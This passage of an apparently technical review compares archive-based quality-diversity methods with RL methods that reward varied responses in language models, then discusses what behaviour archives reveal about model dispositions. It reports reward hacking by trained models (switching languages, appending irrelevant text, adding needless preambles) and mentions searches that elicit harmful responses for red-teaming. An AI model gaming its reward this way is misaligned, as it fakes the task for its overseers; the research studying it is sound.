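The search accounts for a larger share of the gain when users draw fewer samples. Compared with archive fine-tuning followed by GRPO, replaying ordinary samples raised U@16 by 0.7, and switching to the QD archive added another 0.6. The values are rounded and apparently come from single training runs, so the split is only approximate. The replay of ordinary samples used the same balanced sampling as EliteReplay, so comparing the two measures the contribution of the directed search, but not the full value of giving rare strategies more weight.

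Someone who only wants one correct answer out of many samples may not need the search. Replaying ordinary samples gave a pass@128 of 75.6%, slightly higher than EliteReplay's. The search also takes considerable computation. It generated 72,000 candidates, which a separate model had to label, compared with about 102,000 responses generated during GRPO training. The archive of ordinary samples used the same number of candidates as the search. One rival method, DPH-F, also sampled at least 40,000 responses from the base model before training.

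Replay can also reduce accuracy for users who ask only once. EliteReplay's pass@1 on BIRD was 52.5%, compared with 56.9% for archive fine-tuning followed by GRPO. Raising the replay weight from 0.02 to 0.15 lowered pass@1 from 53.4% to 50.3%, while pass@128 stayed between 73.1% and 74.8%. Moussa and colleagues don't report U@k for the other weights, so it is unclear how much variety a developer would lose by choosing a smaller one. On Spider, however, EliteReplay had the highest pass@1 of the trained models in the main comparison, at 78.6%.

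### Collecting strategies during training

An archive can also grow during reinforcement learning, without a search beforehand. The method of d'Aliberti and colleagues stores one example of each new correct solution the model finds to a question. It keeps up to 16 solutions per question and gives each the same weight in replay, however often the model has found it.

Their benchmark has five kinds of task, including coloring a graph, reaching a number by arithmetic, and choosing ingredients for a snack. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it represents. They trained three models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, usually five times each. Adding replay to a variant of GRPO raised average pass@8 by 28 to 44 percentage points and PCMD by 0.13 to 0.29. These results cover more tasks and model families than EliteReplay's, and the repeated runs make a chance result less likely.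 The results don't show whether replay lowers accuracy on a single attempt, because the main measure is pass@8.

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested whether equal weighting matters. When they replayed solutions in proportion to how often the model had found them, keeping everything else the same, it found about 0.6 fewer solutions per graph-coloring question. Average correctness across the tasks didn't change. This supports the QD practice of giving a rare kind of solution its own place, even when the archive comes from ordinary sampling.

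A penalty for moving away from the original model is a simpler way to preserve variety. In tests with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, a penalty strong enough to match the variety from replay reduced correctness on average, though the penalty did better than replay on two tasks where the original model's answers were already varied. The penalty can preserve only the original model's variety, while replay depends on which solutions training finds.

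EliteReplay's directed search could help when the model seldom finds the rarer solutions on its own. Neither team compared its method with the other's, so it is unclear whether a search before training is worth the extra computation.

*DyJR* (2026) instead stores only recent successes, also with a replay weight of 0.05. A strategy the model has stopped using should eventually drop out of this store, whereas EliteReplay's fixed archive keeps it until the end of training.

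### When a program can't check the answer

EliteReplay has been tested in only one set of experiments, with a single 4-billion-parameter model trained on SQL. Larger models can also concentrate on a few solutions. When d'Aliberti and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 128 graph-coloring problems, all 1,024 of its answers were correct, but the eight answers to each problem contained only 1.16 different solutions on average. They didn't train that model, so their result doesn't show that replay would solve the problem at that scale.

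SQL is also convenient because software can check a query's result and identify its structure. Moussa and colleagues expect the method to work for other tasks with checkable answers, such as programming, but note that strategies in math often have no clear structure to compare. *ROAM-GRPO* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether mathematical solutions are valid and distinct, and trains on those the judge accepts. This extends the idea beyond formal queries, but the judge's mistakes can enter the training data. Stories are harder still because they have no correct answer to check.

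Even for SQL, the check is imperfect. One BIRD question asks for the away team that scored the most goals. A query could return every team with the highest score, or only the first, and the results would be the same unless there was a tie. The program compares results on one database, so it may accept both queries even if they would return different results on another.

The reference answers can also be wrong. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* describes existing text-to-SQL data as extremely noisy and warns that wrong labels reverse the training signal. If a reference query is wrong, EliteReplay's archive can store queries that reproduce the error, and training will replay them until the end of the run. A search that tries many unusual approaches may also find more queries that match the reference result by chance. Checking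 a sample of the archived queries by hand, or running them on altered databases, would show how common such errors are.

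## Variety across a population and variety inside one policy

Unlike EliteReplay, some methods use no archive and reward the model directly for varied responses. They address a limitation of every archive: a user who asks the model a question gets a response from the policy, not from the archive.

Suppose a policy gives a certain response with probability 0.001. The chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ draws is $1 - 0.999^n$, and reaching 90% takes

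$$n = \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}300$$

draws. Someone who asks ten times has a 1% chance of seeing it. An archive has to find the response only once. A search that samples the policy at random will need 1,000 draws on average, and after that anyone who opens the archive can read the response. But finding it doesn't change the policy, so the next person who samples the model faces the same odds as before. If training raised the probability to 0.05, 45 draws would be enough for a 90% chance.

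### Multiplying quality by difference

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, present a method called Darling. It is a version of GRPO that compares the responses in a group with one another before rewarding them. If $r(y_i)$ is the quality of a response and the group has $n$ responses, the new reward is

$$r(y_i) \times \frac{\text{number of other responses that differ from } y_i}{n-1}.$$

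A classifier trained on human judgements decides whether two responses mean the same thing. In one example, the model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them play on the double meaning of "bug". Each "bug" joke differs from two of the other three, so its reward is two thirds of its quality. The other two jokes get their full quality as reward.

The three elites in the toy archive of stories show what this does to a policy. Suppose a policy can write only those three kinds of story, and writes kind $i$ with probability $q_i$. On average, a story of kind $i$ differs from a fraction $1 - q_i$ of the others, so its expected reward is its quality times $1 - q_i$. Training stops shifting probability between the kinds once these rewards are equal. Ignoring any penalty for moving away from the starting model, this gives the following probabilities.

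| Story | Quality | Share when only quality counts | Share with Darling's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy romance | 0.9 | 100% | 55.9% |
| Tragic horror | 0.7 | 0% | 43.3% |
| Tragic romance | 0.4 | 0% | 0.8% |

The policy still regularly writes two kinds of story, a large improvement on one. But a reader would need about 290 draws for a 90% chance of seeing the tragic romance, and the policy would stop writing it if its quality were below 0.39, a threshold that an archive doesn't have.

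Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 real user prompts. They measured quality by how often GPT-4o chose the models' responses over reference responses, and variety by the number of distinct answers per prompt on the NoveltyBench benchmark.

| Training | 8B model, win rate | 8B model, distinct answers | 70B model, win rate | 70B model, distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 | 44.6% | 2.95 |
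| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| Darling | 55.2% | 5.49 | 80.4% | 4.26 |

Darling roughly preserved the smaller model's variety and raised the larger model's by 44%, and the win rate also rose. The count of distinct answers isn't a fully independent measure, because the reward's classifier and the benchmark's classifier learned from the same human annotations.

Math gives a better check because the score depends only on correct answers. On four sets of competition problems, GRPO raised the average pass@128 of Qwen3-4B-Base from 50.2% to 53.4%, and Darling raised it to 61.0%. Pass@1 was also higher with Darling than with GRPO, at 26.9% against 23.4%. Rewarding variety therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy on a single attempt, and may help the model find solutions during training.

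Much of the gain in variety on ordinary prompts depended on a change Li and colleagues made to GRPO, which normally divides the differences in reward within a group by their standard deviation. They left this division out. It gives rewards of 0.80 and 0.81 the same effect as rewards of 0 and 1, which magnifies meaningless differences when the reward comes from a noisy quality model. With the division, the 8B model gave only 3.35 distinct answers per prompt.

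### Rewarding the group as a whole

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, measure the variety of a whole group of responses at once. Their method, DQO, turns each response into an embedding of length 1 and puts the dot products of all pairs into a matrix $L$. The determinant of $L$ is the squared volume that the vectors span. For two responses with similarity $s$, it is $1 - s^2$, which is 0 for identical responses and 1 for unrelated ones. For $k$ responses to a prompt, the aim is to maximize

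$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(y_i) + \alpha \log\det(L),$$

minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much variety counts.

Chen and colleagues add 1 to each diagonal entry of the matrix, because the logarithm would otherwise fall towards minus infinity when two responses are nearly the same. They also credit each response only with what it adds to the group. In a group with three identical responses and one unrelated to them, the unrelated response gets a bonus of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and each duplicate gets $\ln\frac{4}{3} \approx 0.29$.

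A model can increase the average distance between its answers by alternating between two very different ones. The determinant avoids this weakness. Chen and colleagues tested this by training models to recommend a city to visit. When they trained with average distance, two cities dominated the 100 recommendations they sampled. Training with the determinant produced the widest range of cities, while the model trained with plain GRPO kept recommending the same one.

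The gains were smaller on general tasks. On school-level math, DQO raised pass@10 from 87.9% to 91.2%, while pass@1 fell from 76.8% to 76.3%. A simpler method that rewards token-level entropy did slightly better on both, with 92.6% and 77.0%. But its responses to general instructions were worse, with an average reward of 4.71, compared with 5.92 for DQO and 5.65 for training on reward alone. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 made DQO's wording more varied but lowered its reward to 5.42.

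### Giving each response a role

MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, trains one model to respond differently under six numbered roles. The system prompt says only "You are role 1", or another number up to 6. Each role writes one response to the same request, and the six responses form a group for GRPO. The reward for variety is the distance to the nearest other response,

$$d(y_i) = \min_{j \neq i} \frac{1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)}{2},$$

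where $e_i$ is the embedding of $y_i$. A response therefore earns little if even one other role has written something similar.

The measures of variety differ most when a group contains duplicates. The table compares two groups of four responses. One group has two pairs of duplicates, with one pair's vectors pointing in the opposite direction from the other's. The other group has four unrelated responses.

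| Measure | Two pairs of duplicates | Four unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance ($1-\cos$) | 1.33 | 1 |
| Darling, share of others that differ | 0.67 | 1 |
| DQO, determinant with 1 added on the diagonal | 5 | 16 |
| MoDA, distance to the nearest | 0 | 0.5 |

Average distance scores the duplicates higher, while the other three measures score the unrelated responses higher. MoDA's measure is the strictest because it gives no credit to a response with an exact copy in the group.

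A quality gate decides which responses can earn this reward. Before training, the original model writes five responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The threshold is

$$\tau = s_{\min} + \alpha\,(s_{\max} - \bar{s}),$$

where $s_{\min}$, $s_{\max}$ and $\bar{s}$ are the lowest, highest and average scores. For scores of 2, 4, 4, 4 and 6 and an $\alpha$ of 0.5, the threshold is 3. The gate can therefore admit responses worse than the original model's average, but it keeps out gibberish. A separate reward for quality continues to favor better responses, and penalties discourage excessive length, the wrong language and mentions of the role.

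In the main test, Qwen3-8B wrote ten responses to each of 100 open-ended requests, with its thinking mode switched off. SBERT diversity, the average distance between the embeddings of the responses, was 0.482 for MoDA, compared with 0.132 for the original model and 0.274 for DivPO, the strongest competing method. DivPO trains a model to prefer rare good responses to common bad ones. For the prompt "Name a shade of blue", 100 responses from MoDA contained 40 different shades, more than twice as many as the original model's. The shade count is a useful check because MoDA's reward optimizes something close to SBERT diversity.

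Without a role in the prompt, the trained model also averaged 73.2% on seven tests of general ability, up from 62.9% before training. More than four fifths of that gain came from two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, and scores on two other tests fell slightly.

Further training runs show that the gate matters a great deal and the number of roles perhaps very little.

| Version | Accuracy without a role | Accuracy with roles | SBERT diversity |
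|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with role prompts | 62.9% | 56.6% | 0.145 |
| Reward for diversity only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Quality plus 10 × diversity, no gate | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| MoDA with a single role | 69.0% | 69.9% | 0.239 |
| MoDA with six roles | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

Without the gate, the model learned to write very different responses that were nearly all wrong. With the gate but only one role, its responses were almost as varied as with six. MoDA's diversity in this comparison is 0.257, but the main result on the same benchmark is 0.482. The extra runs made two passes through the data instead of four, which could explain the gap, but accuracy is 73.2% in both places. The size of MoDA's lead is uncertain until someone resolves this discrepancy.

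The results also varied by task. When the model had to propose a follow-up to earlier scientific papers, MoDA's diversity was 0.176, below DivPO's 0.233 and Darling's 0.541. Darling's proposals scored much lower for quality, but the quality score measured similarity to the paper that scientists actually wrote, which penalizes original ideas. With thinking switched on, MoDA reached a diversity of 0.909 on the open-ended requests, but its quality score on NoveltyBench was 3.39, down from the original model's 4.90.

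### How roles resemble cells

Roles are like the cells of an archive in that there is a fixed number of them and each holds a different response. An application can go through the roles one by one, as a reader can go through the cells, without waiting for an unusual response to appear by chance.

Unlike MoDA's roles, which are only numbered, each cell is defined by the kind of text it holds. The cell for tragic romance holds a tragic romance in every run, whereas nothing in MoDA's training requires role 4 to produce the same kind of response to different prompts. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports that roles sometimes develop recognizable habits, but a user can't know in advance what role 4 will produce. Texts in a cell compete on quality, while MoDA's roles compete on how much they differ from one another. A cell also stores a finished text, whereas a role generates a new one each time.

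One published example shows both the benefit and the limits. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times, while the six roles each named a different book. But four of those books had "night" in the title (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*), and probably not all of them often appear in such lists. A grid with axes for period and genre would have spread the choices in a way the user could see and control.

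MoDA's responses also vary only when someone supplies the roles. Leaving the roles out is meant to restore the model's standard behavior, which suits a question with one right answer. An ordinary user who never sees the system prompt therefore gets varied responses only if the application adds the roles. Similarly, the trained attackers in QDRT vary their prompts because each request names a cell. Darling and DQO instead train the model to vary its responses to the same prompt.

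### Where each approach does better

An archive takes less computation when only a few topics matter. One QDAIF search generated 2,000 texts on one topic. MoDA's main training run on Qwen3-8B generated six responses to each of 10,000 prompts in each of four passes, plus five reference responses per prompt. The total of 290,000 texts equals the output of 145 searches, and training also has to update the model. But the trained model can then respond to any number of new topics, while an archive requires a new search for each.

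Archives also give more control over what varies. A user can define the axes, see which cells are empty and aim the next attempts at them. Training methods depend on a classifier or an embedding that may measure the wrong differences. Before training with Darling, the 70B Llama model recommended Amazon four times out of four when a prompt asked for one place to buy a leather wallet. Afterwards it recommended Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, but it also justified each choice at length, although the user had asked for one suggestion without the thought process. *Mitigating Post-Training Effects on Generative Diversity in Language Models*, a thesis from Berkeley, describes a compromise called SimpleStrat, which needs neither an archive nor training. The model divides the possible answers into groups, and sampling draws from the different groups.

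Both approaches are open to reward hacking, but the damage spreads further in a policy. If a judge overrates repetitive stories, some end up in the archive, where a person can read and remove them. A policy that learns to write repetitively will also do so on prompts that nobody checks. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual wording instead of different meaning, the model switched to other languages on math problems or added remarks about how hard the problems were. Chen and colleagues found that a model rewarded for correct final answers and variety wrote the correct answer and then added irrelevant text to make its responses differ, so they used a model that rates the whole response. After MoDA training, one small model, GLM-4-9B, opened its responses with needless preambles, and removing these raised its quality score from 2.74 to 3.30.

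Archives have a clear advantage for rare kinds of response. All three training methods, like plain GRPO, compare responses only within a small group, so they can't reward a rare response unless it appears there. An archive keeps a rare response once one is found, but it still depends on the model that writes the candidates, and Donaghy and Rastogi point out that every such model has its own distribution, shaped by its training data, architecture and alignment. *Forty Shades of Blue* acknowledges a similar limit for MoDA, whose variety can't exceed what the original model can write.

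The strongest argument for training is that a modest increase in the variety of a model's ordinary responses affects everyone who uses it, while most users will never open an archive. Archives suit people who need to see a whole range of possibilities on one subject. EliteReplay combines the two approaches by training on an archive.

### What an archive shows about a model's dispositions

Readers may draw conclusions from an archive of prompts or behaviors about a model's dispositions, or propensities, meaning what it tends to do as opposed to what it is able to do. *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues that the risks from language models increasingly depend on their propensities as well as their capabilities, and notes that a model's stated preferences often differ from its behavior.

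A filled cell shows that someone can elicit a behavior. It doesn't show how often the behavior occurs when nobody is trying to elicit it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) defines the elicitation probability of a query as the chance that a sampled response to it shows a given behavior. The overall rate is the average of that probability over the queries that users actually send,

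$$\text{rate} = \sum_x P(x)\, p_{\text{elicit}}(x),$$

where $P(x)$ is the share of queries that are $x$.

Suppose a model has a million conversations a day. An elaborate prompt elicits a harmful response half the time but appears in only one conversation in ten million, so it causes harm about once every 20 days. A plain request elicits the same response once in 10,000 attempts but appears in one conversation in 100, so it causes harm about once a day. A search for effective attacks would keep the elaborate prompt and discard the plain one, although the plain one causes harm 20 times as often.

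*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* estimates risk from a distribution of queries by examining the highest elicitation probabilities and how they grow with the number of queries. For example, the 99th percentile suggests the highest probability to expect among 100 queries, and the 99.99th suggests the highest among 10,000.

Instructions can also produce traits that a model doesn't show by default. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), one model scored 2.41 when prompted to show introversion at level 3 and 0.03 without that prompt, although the statistical model fitted the unprompted answers poorly. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) tried to induce 24 traits using four methods, including system prompts, and only 24 of 240 runs failed to move the intended trait by a set minimum. If nearly any trait will appear on request, a full grid of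 traits is better evidence of how well a model follows instructions than of its character.

Comparing models gives stronger evidence. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) studied models whose fine-tuning had linked two behaviors. The prompts asked for one behavior and did not mention the other. The unmentioned behavior appeared in 45% to 56% of responses, depending on the model, but in none from a model without that fine-tuning. The prompts were the same, so the difference must come from the training. Researchers could make the same kind of comparison with an archive by running its prompts on a model before and after training and counting how often each behavior appeared. They would also need to look for behaviors outside the archive's axes, since a grid built around the requested behavior would have missed the linked one.

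An empty cell is even harder to interpret. The mutation model may be unable to write a suitable prompt, the judge may have misclassified a success, or the combination of traits may be impossible. The search may also have stopped too soon. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate per attempt could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. That limit applies only to the kinds of attempt the search made.

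### Evolving personas

There seems to be little archive-based work on a model's own character. The nearest studies evolve personas, which are descriptions of people for a language model to imitate. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) evolves programs that write 25 personas for any given situation, using AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models rewrite code. Each persona answers a questionnaire, and the search scores each program on six measures of how widely the answers vary. It keeps the best program on each measure in each of ten parallel populations, so it can hold up to 60 programs.

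On ten questionnaires that the search hadn't used, the best program's personas covered 82% of the possible range of answers, compared with 73% for a random sample from a large set of personas based on US demographic statistics and 65% for a program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to maximize variety. As with QDAIF, the search improved on just asking for variety, but it produced a program that works for new situations rather than an archive.

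Two other studies evolve personas. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) enlarges a pool of personas for creative writing by mutating existing ones and keeping only the variants that increase the pool's spread. It evaluates novelty and density separately because a combined score could reward a few outliers around an unchanged core. In *TerraLingua* (2026), simulated agents have numerical traits such as honesty and neuroticism, and their offspring inherit mutated versions.

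In all three studies, the researchers or their programs assign the personality, so the results show which roles a model can play. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) comes closer to studying the model itself. It trains one model to write prompts that elicit specified behaviors from another, including aberrant ones described in a psychology manual. However, it doesn't use an archive. The evidence about archives therefore concerns texts, prompts and solution strategies, and applying it to character would be extrapolation.

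Paglieri and colleagues point out that a population covering every kind of person can be resampled to match any real distribution, provided that someone knows that distribution. Similarly, an archive of a model's behaviors could supply a list of behaviors to look for, but researchers would have to measure their frequencies in ordinary conversations.
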